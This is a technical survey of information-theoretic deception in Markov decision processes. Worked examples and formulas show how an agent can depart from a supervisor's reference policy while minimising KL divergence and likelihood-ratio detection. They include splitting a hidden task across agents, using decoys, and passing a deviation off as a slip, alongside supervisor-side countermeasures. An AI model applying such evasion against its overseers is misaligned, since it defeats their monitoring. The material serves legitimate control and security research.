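# Information-theoretic deception and controlled information leakage in Markov decision processes

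## The agent, the observer and the quantities used to measure what leaks

Information-theoretic deception is a part of control theory that studies agents with something to hide from an observer. The agent, which may be a robot, a program or a household battery, acts in a partly random environment while the observer sees some of what happens and draws inferences. The agent chooses how to act so that it keeps those inferences weak and still completes its task. It deceives by changing the probabilities of what the observer will see, without needing to make a false statement. Controlled information leakage is the same problem described by how much the observer learns, which the agent's choices can increase or decrease. The theory of Markov decision processes provides the model of acting under chance, and the information theory that Claude Shannon set out in 1948 provides the units for measuring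 what the observer learns.

### A courier, two roads and a bridge

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for every state and action, fixed probabilities of moving to each next state. For example, suppose a courier starts at a depot and has a parcel for a customer. She can take the hill road, which is always open, or head for a bridge that is open three mornings in four. If the bridge is shut, a guard sends her to the hill road. This MDP has four states (depot, hill road, bridge and customer), and the courier has a choice only at the depot. If she heads for the hill, she reaches the hill road with probability 1. If she heads for the bridge, she reaches the bridge with probability 3/4 and the hill road with probability 1/4. Both roads lead to the customer, where she stays.

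A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) uses the general definition, which lets those probabilities depend on the whole history of states and actions. In a *stationary* policy, they depend only on the current state. Suppose the courier's policy is to head for the bridge with probability 2/3 and for the hill with probability 1/3.

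A *path* is the sequence of states she passes through, without the actions. Under a stationary policy $\pi$ its probability is a product over the steps, and each step adds up all the actions that could have produced it:

$$\Pr(s_0 s_1 \dots s_n)=\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\;\sum_{a}\pi(s_k,a)\,P(s_k,a,s_{k+1}).$$

The path over the bridge has probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The path over the hill has probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, where the 1/3 comes from mornings when she chose the hill and the remaining 1/6 from mornings when the guard turned her away. These two probabilities make up her *path distribution*. Someone who sees only which road she takes cannot tell whether she chose the hill or found the bridge closed, and the courier can use this ambiguity.

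The *occupation measure* is the expected number of times she takes a given action in a given state over a path:

$$x_{s,a}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(s_t=s)\,\pi(s,a).$$

At the depot, the expected count $x_{s,a}$ is 2/3 for the bridge and 1/3 for the hill, since she chooses there once. Because the entries are counts, they can exceed 1. If the guard sent her back to the depot to choose again and she always chose the bridge, the bridge entry would be 4/3. For a stationary policy, the ratio $x_{s,a}/\sum_{a'}x_{s,a'}$ equals $\pi(s,a)$, so one can search over expected counts and then compute the policy from them. This relation holds wherever the counts are finite, which excludes the customer's address.

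Most tasks in this field are to reach a set of states $R$, written $\lozenge R$. A path fulfils the task if it includes at least one state in $R$. For the delivery, $R$ contains only the customer's address, and every policy succeeds with probability 1. If the courier also has a private errand on the hill, $R$ for that task contains only the hill road. Her policy fulfils it half the time, whereas always heading for the bridge would fulfil it a quarter of the time.

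A temporal logic task is a formula about the order and recurrence of events, such as "visit A and afterwards B" or "never enter C". When success can be confirmed in finite time, the task reduces to reaching a set of states. In *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) do this by attaching to each state a small automaton that records how much of the task is done. The target is then the set of enlarged states in which the automaton records the task as complete.

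### What the agent hides, and from whom

Suppose the courier's company has told her always to head for the bridge. The company is then a *supervisor*, the instruction is its *reference policy*, and she wants to hide that she departs from it. In the model of Karabag and colleagues, agent and supervisor both know the dynamics, and the supervisor sees the transitions between states but not the actions, so one trip over the hill does not prove that the courier disobeyed. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, a 2025 paper, the supervisor sees both states and actions, but only at certain moments, and the agent does not know when it acts whether it is being watched. If this supervisor saw the courier turn towards the hill even once, it would know she had disobeyed.

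An agent doing nothing illicit may still want to hide which path it will take. A security robot, for example, may be fully authorized to patrol but need to keep an intruder from guessing where it will be. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, look for the policy whose paths are least predictable among policies that complete the task. The observer may know both the dynamics and the policy, but can only use them to work out probabilities, because the robot chooses its actions at random as it goes. The observer may also see the states the robot has already visited, but must not know the results of future random draws.

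Then there are secrets about the initial state, the current state or the history: where the courier started, say, or whether she took the hill on purpose. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, assume a well-informed observer who knows the dynamics, the odds of each starting state and the policy. This observer sees no actions and may not see the states cleanly either. What reaches it is the output of an *observation function*, a rule, possibly random, that turns the true state into a signal, as a camera does that sometimes misreads. Leaving actions unseen is a convenience, Shi and colleagues remark, since one can fold the action into the state and let the observation function reveal as much of it as one likes. (The yes-or-no demand that no observation ever make the secret certain is *opacity*.)

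Private data are the remaining case, and the usual example is the agent's *reward*, the numbers that describe what it is trying to achieve. An observer after the reward does not care much which road the courier took this morning. It wants to know what she is up to in general, and the standard tool is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works back from behaviour to a reward that would make the behaviour optimal. The literature equips this observer in several ways:

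- In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) the observer has the policy itself. Many rewards fit any policy (a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal), so the reconstruction looks for one that makes the observed policy best by a wide margin and prefers small numbers.
- *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) considers observers with a sample of trajectories and observers with the exact occupation measure.
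- The observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) holds beliefs over a list of candidate rewards, one of them true and at least one a decoy.

*Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) protects the reward function with differential privacy, which limits how much the distribution of outputs may change when one protected input changes.

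These assumptions are not interchangeable, because an agent that hides a departure must conceal its policy. A supervisor who learned the policy would know whether the agent had departed. When the agent hides a secret fact instead, the observer is assumed to know the policy already. This is the more cautious assumption, since a secret that is safe only while the policy is unknown is lost once the policy gets out.

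### Two meanings of "supervisory control"

Karabag and colleagues use "supervisory control" to mean issuing a reference policy and monitoring whether the agent follows it. Since the 1980s, however, control theorists have mostly used the phrase for Ramadge and Wonham's framework for *discrete-event systems*, which are automata that move from state to state as events occur. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, restate the classical version before extending it to controllers that can force events. In the classical version, the controller can forbid some events, called controllable, but not the rest, called uncontrollable. After each sequence of observed events, the controller issues a list of permitted next events, which must include every uncontrollable event that could come next. The system then determines which permitted event happens.

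This controller is an *event-disabling supervisor*. For the courier, it would be a lockable gate at the depot end of the hill road, which could stop her from choosing the hill but could not affect the closing of the bridge. The company has only a reference policy and no gate. Karabag and colleagues note that in the probabilistic form of the classical theory, the controller disables events at random, whereas in their setting the agent does the random disabling and the supervisor prescribes the probabilities. Statistics enters because the agent can depart from these instructions, as she could not with a locked gate, and her departure can be more or less visible.

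### Four quantities, computed on the courier

The *entropy* of a random outcome $X$ is the average uncertainty about it:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Savas and colleagues use base 2 and Karabag and colleagues use natural logarithms, so comparing their figures requires converting them to the same unit. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) explain in *Information Theory* that the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine $X$ lies between $H(X)$ and $H(X)+1$, with $H$ in bits. The courier's two roads have probability 1/2 each, so the entropy of her path is 1 bit, the maximum for two roads. If she obeyed the company, the entropy would still be 0.811 bits, all of it due to the bridge.

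*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains about $X$ once the observer has seen $Y$:

$$H(X\mid Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{1}{p(x\mid y)}.$$

Let $X$ now be her choice at the depot and $Y$ the road on which an observer who knows her policy sees her. Before any sighting, the observer gives the bridge probability 2/3 and the hill 1/3, so the entropy of $X$ is 0.918 bits. With probability 1/2 the observer sees her on the bridge, which reveals her choice and reduces the entropy to 0 bits. Otherwise it sees her on the hill, either because she chose the hill (probability 1/3) or because the bridge was closed (probability 1/6). The probability that she chose the hill is then 2/3, and the entropy is again 0.918 bits. The average entropy after a sighting is 0.459 bits, but this combines a sighting that fully reveals her choice with one that leaves the observer exactly as unsure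 as before, though it now considers the hill more likely.

*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives it in two equivalent forms, the simpler being

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

For the courier this is 0.918 − 0.459 = 0.459 bits, half of the observer's initial uncertainty. Mutual information is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Keeping mutual information low is equivalent to keeping conditional entropy high when $H(X)$ is fixed, but the agent's policy can change $H(X)$. If the courier always heads for the bridge, an observer who knows her policy already knows her choice, so the mutual information and the conditional entropy are both 0.

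*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$KL(Q_1\,\|\,Q_2)=\sum_x Q_1(x)\log\frac{Q_1(x)}{Q_2(x)}.$$

It is the expected log-likelihood ratio between them when the outcomes really come from $Q_1$, and hypothesis testing ties it to how fast an observer can tell the two apart. Take the courier's path distribution (1/2 bridge, 1/2 hill) as $Q_1$ and the distribution under the company's reference policy (3/4 bridge, 1/4 hill) as $Q_2$. Then

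$$KL=\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{3/4}+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{1/4}\approx 0.208\text{ bits},$$

or 0.144 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.189 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance and the order matters. Karabag and colleagues put the agent's distribution first, which makes the average run over what the agent really does. The divergence is infinite if $Q_1$ gives some probability to an outcome that $Q_2$ rules out.

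### Processing cannot add information

That last clause bites as soon as the company can see actions. The reference policy never heads for the hill and the courier does so a third of the time, so the divergence between the two full records, actions included, is infinite. With the actions deleted it is 0.208 bits. This is an extreme case of the *data-processing inequality*: whatever one does to a record, whether by deleting parts, blurring it or adding noise, the two distributions behind it do not become easier to tell apart. If $T$ is the processing, random or not, then

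$$KL(T(Q_1)\,\|\,T(Q_2))\le KL(Q_1\,\|\,Q_2).$$

A matching inequality holds for mutual information. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, a chain that textbooks write $X\to Y\to Z$, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

If the observer sees the road only through a camera that reports the wrong road a quarter of the time, the KL divergence from the reference policy drops from 0.208 to 0.047 bits, and the mutual information between the courier's choice and the report drops from 0.459 to 0.093 bits.

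By the inequality, a bound proved against an observer with the full record also holds for every observer with a coarser version of it. A bound proved against a coarser observer may not hold for a better-informed one, so a bound of 0.208 bits for someone watching the roads does not limit what someone standing at the depot could learn. The inequality also relies on the chain condition. If the camera's operator also overheard the courier name her road at the depot, the report could contain information that never passed through $Y$, and $I(X;Y)$ would no longer limit what it reveals.

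## Departing from a supervisor's instructions while staying statistically close to them

The courier's company wants her always to head for the bridge, but suppose she must get her errand on the hill done on at least half of her mornings. Karabag and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. The agent knows the reference policy $\pi^S$, has a target set $R$ of its own and must reach it with probability at least $\nu$. With $\Gamma^\pi$ for the path distribution under a policy $\pi$, the agent solves

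$$\min_{\pi}\;KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi}\,\|\,\Gamma^{\pi^S}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\lozenge R)\ge\nu .$$

The courier chooses only the probability of heading for the hill. The divergence grows with this probability, so she should choose the smallest value that her errand allows, which is one third. This is the policy from the previous section, and its divergence is 0.144 nats, the unit used for all divergences below. The constraint doesn't include the supervisor's own task, so the agent may neglect that task as far as resemblance to the reference allows.

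### Why KL divergence

Karabag and colleagues justify using KL divergence partly with an argument from coding. If someone builds the shortest possible code for paths assuming that the agent follows the reference policy, the KL divergence is the average extra length the code needs when the agent follows another policy. When this excess is small, the reference policy explains the behaviour almost as well as the agent's actual policy does. This is a reasonable notion of plausibility, although it doesn't involve anyone trying to detect the deviation.

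Sanov's theorem, which concerns rare events, supplies another reason. Suppose that $n$ obedient paths happen, by luck, to reach $R$ a fraction $\nu$ of the time. The theorem gives the exponential rate at which such accidents become rarer as $n$ grows, and it identifies what the paths most probably look like when one occurs. Karabag and colleagues put the probability at roughly $\exp(-n\,KL^*)$, where $KL^*$ is the minimum in the problem above, and conclude that the optimal agent imitates the likeliest accident. (This is exact only in a special case, to which the grid example below leads.)

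The likelihood-ratio test provides the reason for using KL divergence that is most closely tied to detection. The supervisor computes $\log\Pr(\text{path}\mid\pi^A)-\log\Pr(\text{path}\mid\pi^S)$, where $\pi^A$ is the agent's policy, and accuses the agent if the result exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false accusations catches the departing agent more often. The average of this score when the agent follows $\pi^A$ is the KL divergence, so an agent that minimizes the divergence minimizes the supervisor's average score. The supervisor must know $\pi^A$ to compute the score. Because this assumption favors the supervisor, Patil, Karabag and colleagues (2023) call this the worst case for the agent in *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach*.

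They also cite a guarantee that covers every test, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{accuse}\mid\pi^S)+\Pr(\text{acquit}\mid\pi^A)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-KL}.$$

The left side adds the rate of false accusations to the rate of missed departures. A supervisor who accuses at random has a sum of 1, and one who never errs has a sum of 0. The inequality is loose when the agent hides well. At a divergence of 0, the true sum is 1 but the bound is only 1/2. At a divergence of 3, the bound is 0.025, which guarantees the agent almost no protection from detection.

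### From whole paths to single states

A path's probability is a product over its steps, so the log-likelihood ratio of a path is a sum over its steps. Let $p^{\pi}(s,q)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)P(s,a,q)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $q$ under a stationary policy $\pi$, and let $x_s$ be the expected number of visits to $s$. Averaging the sum under the agent's policy and collecting the terms by state gives

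$$KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi}\,\|\,\Gamma^{\pi^S}\big)=\sum_s x_s\;KL\big(p^{\pi}(s,\cdot)\,\|\,p^{\pi^S}(s,\cdot)\big).$$

Each visit to a state adds a penalty for the difference between the agent's next-state distribution and the one under the reference policy. The penalty is zero wherever the agent follows the reference policy.

The same formula shows why the agent gains nothing from varying its behaviour with the time or the history. Suppose the reference policy turns left or right at a junction with equal probability and the agent passes the junction twice. Turning right with probability 0.9 the first time and 0.5 the second gives a total KL divergence of 0.368 nats. Turning right with probability 0.7 both times gives the same expected number of right turns but a divergence of only 0.165 nats. Because KL divergence is convex, averaging the agent's behaviour over its visits to a state never increases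 the total. It also leaves the expected counts unchanged, and therefore the probability of reaching the target. Karabag and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that some stationary policy does at least as well as any other policy. They assume that the reference policy is also stationary, since otherwise the divergence added by the same behaviour would change from one visit to the next.

With stationary policies, the agent can search over occupation measures. Let $y_{s,q}=\sum_a x_{s,a}P(s,a,q)$ be the expected number of moves from $s$ to $q$. The problem becomes

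$$\min_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,q} y_{s,q}\log\frac{y_{s,q}}{x_s\,p^{\pi^S}(s,q)}$$

subject to two linear conditions. Expected departures from each state must equal expected arrivals, counting the start as one arrival at the initial state, and the expected number of moves into $R$ must be at least $\nu$. The function $u\log(u/v)$ is convex in $u$ and $v$ together, and both $y_{s,q}$ and $x_s=\sum_a x_{s,a}$ are linear in the unknowns, so the whole problem is convex and any local minimum is a global one. The agent then recovers its policy from the ratios $x_{s,a}/x_s$. There is one unknown for each pair of state and action, or 1,600 for a grid of 400 squares with four moves each.

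### When the divergence is infinite

The courier's divergence is finite only because the bridge sometimes closes, which makes the hill road possible under the reference policy.

In larger systems, the divergence can be infinite for less obvious reasons. The reference policy may eventually enter a group of states that it never leaves, and an agent that enters such a group and then leaves has made a transition that is impossible under the reference policy. The divergence is also infinite if the agent keeps returning forever to states that the reference policy eventually leaves for good. To check whether a finite value exists, one can delete every action that might produce a transition the reference policy never makes, then see whether the agent can still reach $R$ with probability $\nu$ using the remaining actions.

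This analysis also shrinks the convex program. Once the agent has reached $R$, it has no reason to deviate further. If it enters a group of states outside $R$ that the reference policy never leaves, it can no longer reach $R$ while keeping the KL divergence finite, so it may as well obey. The program therefore needs variables only for the remaining states.

### A four-state example

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the problem with an MDP in which the agent makes one move and stops. Action $\beta$ leads to the agent's target with probability 0.1 and to the two other end states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. Two other actions are deterministic, with $\gamma$ leading to the target and $\alpha$ to one of the other end states. The reference policy always takes $\beta$, but the agent must reach the target with probability at least 0.2.

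If the agent always takes $\gamma$, it ends at the target every time, where the reference policy ends one time in ten. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)=2.30$. This agent succeeds five times as often as it needs to and pays for the surplus. Taking $\gamma$ with probability $w$ and $\beta$ otherwise, it reaches the target with probability $0.1+0.9w$, which equals 0.2 when $w$ is 1/9. Karabag and colleagues report this as 0.89 on $\beta$ and 0.11 on $\gamma$. The probabilities of the other end states both shrink by the factor 8/9, so

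$$KL=0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}=0.139-0.094=0.044,$$

about a fiftieth of the cost of always taking $\gamma$.

With a divergence of 0.044 nats, a supervisor who sees a single path can do little better than guess whether the agent is deceptive. The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here that event is reaching the target, so the total variation is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The error rates of the best possible test on one path sum to 1 minus the total variation, which is 0.9. (The Bretagnolle–Huber bound guarantees only that the sum is at least 0.48.) In this test, the supervisor accuses the agent whenever it ends at the target. The supervisor then wrongly accuses an obedient agent 10% of the time and misses the deceptive one 80% of the time. If the agent instead always takes $\gamma$, the same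 test always detects it, and the error rates sum to 0.1.

### A 20 by 20 grid and the cost of the task itself

The 2019 version by Karabag and colleagues gives a larger example, in which a robot starts in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions. The supervisor wants the robot to visit a yellow square and then a green one, and the reference policy does this in the least expected time. The agent's goal is to reach a red square with probability 0.3, but the reference policy reaches that square with probability 0.00003. The optimal deceptive policy has a divergence of 2.975 from the reference policy.

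The agent follows the reference policy until it reaches the yellow square, because departing earlier would add a lot of statistical divergence. At the yellow square, the reference policy goes left and the agent tries to go right. In the region to the right, the reference policy itself goes down, towards the red square, so an agent that gets there can follow it for a while without adding to the divergence. If a supervisor objects to the right turn, the agent can claim that it slipped.

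Karabag and colleagues concede that this agent is still easy to detect, because the reference policy follows nearly a single route. With a looser reference policy, which reaches the red square with probability 0.007, the divergence falls to 0.899. (How a supervisor should choose the reference with this in mind is the next section's subject.)

How much of the 2.975 could a cleverer agent have avoided? The data-processing inequality gives a limit. Suppose the supervisor throws away everything about the path except whether it reached the red square. Each distribution over paths collapses to a coin flip, with success probability 0.3 for the agent and 0.00003 for the reference policy, and the divergence can only go down. So for success probabilities $a$ and $b$,

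$$KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi^A}\,\|\,\Gamma^{\pi^S}\big)\;\ge\;a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Karabag and colleagues use this inequality to simplify the supervisor's problem, but it also gives a lower bound for the agent's. Any policy that reaches the red square with probability 0.3 has a divergence of at least the right-hand side with $a=0.3$. The table lists these lower bounds beside the published values, including those for a second grid in the 2021 version, where the supervisor has two green squares to reach and the agent again wants to reach a red one with probability 0.3.

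| Grid and reference policy | Chance that the reference reaches the red square | Divergence of the optimal agent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, strict | 0.00003 | 2.975 | 2.51 |
| 2019, looser | 0.007 | 0.899 | 0.88 |
| 2021, strict | 0.0001 | 2.662 | 2.15 |
| 2021, looser | 0.001 | 1.462 | 1.46 |

In every row the floor makes up at least four fifths of the divergence. The agent is detectable mostly because it keeps arriving somewhere an obedient agent almost never goes, and no choice of route can hide that. Under the looser references, the agent adds essentially no divergence beyond the floor. The small gap in the second row could come from rounding, since the paper gives the probability 0.007 to one significant digit.

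The strict references leave gaps of about half a nat above the floor. The agent would meet the floor exactly if it could draw 30% of its paths from those on which an obedient robot happens to end at the red square and 70% from the rest. But an obedient robot reaches the red square by repeatedly slipping in the right direction, and the agent can choose its moves but not its slips. It has to steer there deliberately, which makes its paths easier to tell apart from the obedient robot's. A looser reference policy presumably leaves more of the route to choices of action and less to slips, which would explain why the gap closes.

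The same observation limits the argument from Sanov's theorem. The event that at least 30% of $n$ obedient paths reach the red square depends only on a count of successes, so in the first row its probability falls at the floor's rate of 2.51 per path, not at 2.975. When that event occurs, the distribution of the paths is most likely close to the perfect disguise. The optimal agent produces that distribution only when it meets the floor, as it does in the four-state example.

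### Whether the optimal policy is the hardest to detect

Karabag and colleagues conclude from simulations that their policy is "the least likely to be detected under the likelihood-ratio test". They compared it with two alternatives that keep the agent's occupation measure close to the reference one, and the later comparison of measures covers the results for those alternatives. Their conclusion needs a condition to hold in general.

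When the optimal policy meets the floor, no other policy that fulfils the task is harder to detect, at any rate of false accusations. In that case, the likelihood ratio depends only on whether the agent reached its target, so the rest of the path gives the supervisor no further evidence. Any other policy that fulfils the task reaches the target at least as often, so the supervisor could detect it at least as well by checking only whether the agent reached the target.

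When there is a gap, the ranking can depend on the test. Suppose a supervisor sees whether an agent enters a building by the front door, the side door or the roof hatch, or stays outside. The agent must get in for certain, which the reference policy does not manage, and it has two plans:

| | Front door | Side door | Roof hatch | Stays outside | KL from reference | Lowest sum of errors on one path |
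|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.35 | | |
| Plan A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.638 | 0.53 |
| Plan B | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.788 | 0.65 |

Plan A has the lowest KL divergence, and mixing in some of plan B only raises it. Yet a supervisor who observes one path and minimizes the sum of errors does worse against plan B. A supervisor who tolerates false accusations only 1% of the time accuses only agents seen at the hatch, and so catches plan B more often than plan A (20% of the time versus 8%). Using the hatch twenty times as often as the reference policy does greatly increases plan B's KL divergence, whereas the sum of errors depends only on how much probability moves.

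The agent minimizes the average log-likelihood ratio, but the supervisor acts when the ratio on a particular path passes a threshold, and two policies with equal averages can pass it with different frequencies. *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2024) mentions, among related work, the alternative of directly limiting the probability that the ratio exceeds the threshold, which requires the agent to know the threshold. The KL formulation does not require this, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a lower bound on the sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities of any test the supervisor uses.

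### Continuous states and control by simulation

A drone has a position and a speed rather than a square on a grid, and the convex program does not carry over directly. Patil and colleagues replace the required success probability with a cost $C$ that the agent wants to keep low, such as energy used or time spent in danger, and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}[C]+\lambda\,KL\big(\pi^A\,\|\,\pi^S\big),$$

where the divergence is between the distributions of the full records. In this model the supervisor sees actions as well as states. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much cost the agent will accept in order to resemble the reference. One can solve the problem by working backwards from the final time, but this requires the best achievable value at every point of a continuous space, and the work grows rapidly with the number of dimensions.

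If the dynamics are deterministic, *path integral control* avoids that calculation. At each step, the agent simulates many futures under the reference policy and gives each the weight $\exp(-C/\lambda)$, so futures with lower $C$ count for more. It then samples one future in proportion to the weights, takes its first action and repeats the process. Patil and colleagues prove that as the number of simulations grows, the distribution of the chosen actions converges to the optimal distribution.

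The method needs deterministic dynamics because reweighting whole futures changes the odds of everything in them, including chance events that the agent does not control. The robot on the grid did not reach the lower bound for the same reason. With deterministic dynamics, all the randomness comes from the choice of actions, so the agent can realize the reweighted distribution. But the reference policy must be random, since this supervisor sees actions.

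In Patil and colleagues' example, a vehicle that can accelerate and turn must reach a region 45 units away in 50 time steps, and the agent wants to avoid areas under fire on the way. Only 4% of paths under the reference policy are safe. The agent runs 100,000 simulations per step, and as $\lambda$ falls, both the share of safe paths and the log-likelihood ratio rise. At the first step, about 4,000 of the simulated paths should be safe. If the reference policy succeeded as rarely as it did on the strict 2019 grid, only about three would be. Patil and colleagues leave the number of simulations required to future work, and it is likely to matter most for the tasks that are hardest to hide.

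### Teams that share the risk

Probine and colleagues consider $n$ agents, each with its own MDP and reference policy, who succeed if any one of them reaches its target. This fits surveillance, where a single drone can bring back the footage. One planner chooses all the policies in advance, and the agents then act independently without communicating. If agent $i$ reaches its target with probability $p_i$, the team succeeds with probability $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. The planner requires this to be at least $\nu$ and minimizes the largest divergence of any agent. The success condition is not convex, but the global optimum can be found by solving a sequence of convex problems, and the computation grows linearly with $n$. Planning for the agents jointly could make the team as a whole less detectable, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with $n$ and the agents would have to communicate.

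Spreading a task across several agents can make each agent's deviation harder to detect. Suppose ten agents face the conditions of the strict 2019 grid, each with a reference policy that reaches the target with probability 0.00003, and the team needs a 0.3 probability that at least one of them reaches it. If they share the task equally, each agent needs a success probability of only 0.035. The minimum KL divergence from the reference policy, calculated from the success probabilities alone, is then 0.21 per agent, compared with 2.51 for one agent doing the whole task. A supervisor who judges each agent separately therefore has much less evidence of deviation. But the agents act independently, so their divergences add up, and a supervisor who pools the ten records sees a total divergence of at least 2.13, a minimum only 15% below that for a single agent.

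In a second version of the problem, the supervisor removes suspects. It starts with a prior probability that each agent is deceptive, updates it from the observed paths by Bayes' rule, and removes the set of agents most likely to include a deceiver, subject to a budget for losing useful ones. The agents choose their policies to maximize the budget at which the remaining agents still complete the task, and some may serve as decoys whose removal uses up the budget. The supervisor's beliefs depend on paths that don't yet exist when the agents plan, so Probine and colleagues replace the random log-likelihood ratio in Bayes' formula with its average, which is again the KL divergence. The formula is not linear in that ratio, so the substitution can overstate or understate the supervisor's average suspicion.

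## Choosing instructions that make departures easy to detect

A supervisor who expects deception can choose the reference policy so that deception is hard to hide. In the version of the problem that Karabag and colleagues study, the supervisor moves first and announces a reference policy. The agent then picks the least conspicuous policy that completes its own task. The supervisor wants even that policy to stand out, so it solves

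$$\max_{\pi^S}\;\min_{\pi^A}\;KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi^A}\,\|\,\Gamma^{\pi^S}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi^A}(\lozenge R^A)\ge\nu^A,\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi^S}(\lozenge R^S_i)\ge\nu^S_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $R^A$ is the agent's target and the sets $R^S_i$ are the supervisor's targets, each with a required probability. This is a *maximin* problem because the supervisor maximizes the smallest divergence available to the agent. The inner minimization is the agent's convex program. To state the problem, the supervisor must know which rival task the agent might have and how often the agent needs to succeed.

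### Two instructions for the same job

In the four-state MDP, suppose the supervisor wants the agent to end in one of the two states other than the agent's target with probability at least 0.9, and the agent now needs to reach its target with probability only 0.1. The instruction "always take $\beta$" meets the supervisor's requirement, but it also takes an obedient agent to its target with probability 0.1, so the agent can achieve its goal by obeying, with a divergence of 0. The instruction "always take $\alpha$" also meets the supervisor's requirement, but an obedient agent never ends at the target, so an agent that departs from the instruction to reach it has infinite divergence.

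When the agent takes $\alpha$, it leaves no evidence nine times out of ten. But each success proves that it disobeyed, so if it takes $\alpha$ on 20 paths, it has an 88% chance of revealing its disobedience at least once.

The infinite value is also sensitive to small changes in the instruction. If the instruction were to take $\alpha$ 99% of the time and $\beta$ 1%, the smallest divergence would fall to 0.37 nats. The supervisor would lose little in practice, though, because an obedient agent would reach the target on one path in a thousand, while the deceptive agent would still reach it on one in ten.

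If a reference policy completes the supervisor's tasks and never reaches the agent's target, it is optimal. The problem is difficult when an agent that follows instructions sometimes reaches the target anyway, either by chance or because the supervisor's task leads there.

### Why the best instructions are hard to find

Another small example from Karabag and colleagues shows the difficulty. The agent makes one move and stops in $q_1$, $q_2$ or $q_3$. It must be certain to end in $q_1$ or $q_2$, and only action $c$ guarantees this, so it takes $c$ whatever its instructions are. The supervisor has no task of its own.

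| Action | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | Divergence if the reference always takes this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| $b$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| $c$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The best instruction is $a$, but if a supervisor starts from $b$, every small change lowers the divergence. An even mixture of $a$ and $b$ gives 1.20, less than either action alone. Both $a$ and $b$ are therefore local optima, and a search that accepts only improvements can stop at $b$. A continuous, one-to-one change of variables does not help, because it moves the two optima without merging them.

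The agent has no choice in this example, so the problem is nonconvex even against a fixed agent. In their 2019 version, Karabag and colleagues handle a fixed agent by splitting the objective into a concave part and a convex part, replacing the convex part with a linear approximation, solving the resulting problem and repeating. This finds a local optimum, which may not be the global one.

The 2021 version proves that the full problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. The proof starts from one of these, the set partition problem: given some items and a list of groups of them, decide whether one can choose groups so that every item is in exactly one chosen group. Matsui showed in 1996 how to encode this problem as minimizing a product of two linear quantities under linear constraints.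 The product can get as low as a certain threshold only if suitable groups exist.

Karabag and colleagues then build an MDP in which the supervisor has to minimize the same product. The agent makes a single move and must reach an end state $w_1$ with probability 1/2. Only one action is good enough, and it leads to $w_1$ and another end state $w_2$ with probability 1/2 each. If an obedient agent reaches these states with probabilities $k_1$ and $k_2$, the divergence is

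$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2k_1}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2k_2}=-\tfrac12\ln(4k_1k_2).$$

The supervisor maximizes it by minimizing $k_1k_2$ under Matsui's constraints, which the supervisor's tasks impose. Anyone who could always find the best reference policy could therefore solve the puzzle.

A linear program can easily find a reference policy that fulfils the supervisor's tasks. The problem is hard because of the divergence. The hardness proof also relies on instances with many tasks, since the supervisor's list of tasks grows with the size of the puzzle, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is for a supervisor with one task.

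### Searching state by state

Karabag and colleagues look for good reference policies with the *alternating direction method of multipliers*, a technique for splitting a large optimization problem into small ones. The method suits this problem because the divergence is a sum over states, and the states affect one another only through the constraints.

The method keeps two copies of each party's occupation measure. In every round, it

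1. updates the first copy one state at a time, ignoring the constraints that link the states;
2. moves the second copy to the nearest point that satisfies those constraints;
3. adds the remaining disagreement between the copies to a running total, which penalizes disagreement in the next round.

The problem at each state has about one unknown per action, whereas the full problem has about one per state-action pair. But each smaller problem is still a nonconvex maximin problem. Karabag and colleagues say that they know of no convergence guarantee for the method here, and that no existing result for nonconvex problems applies.

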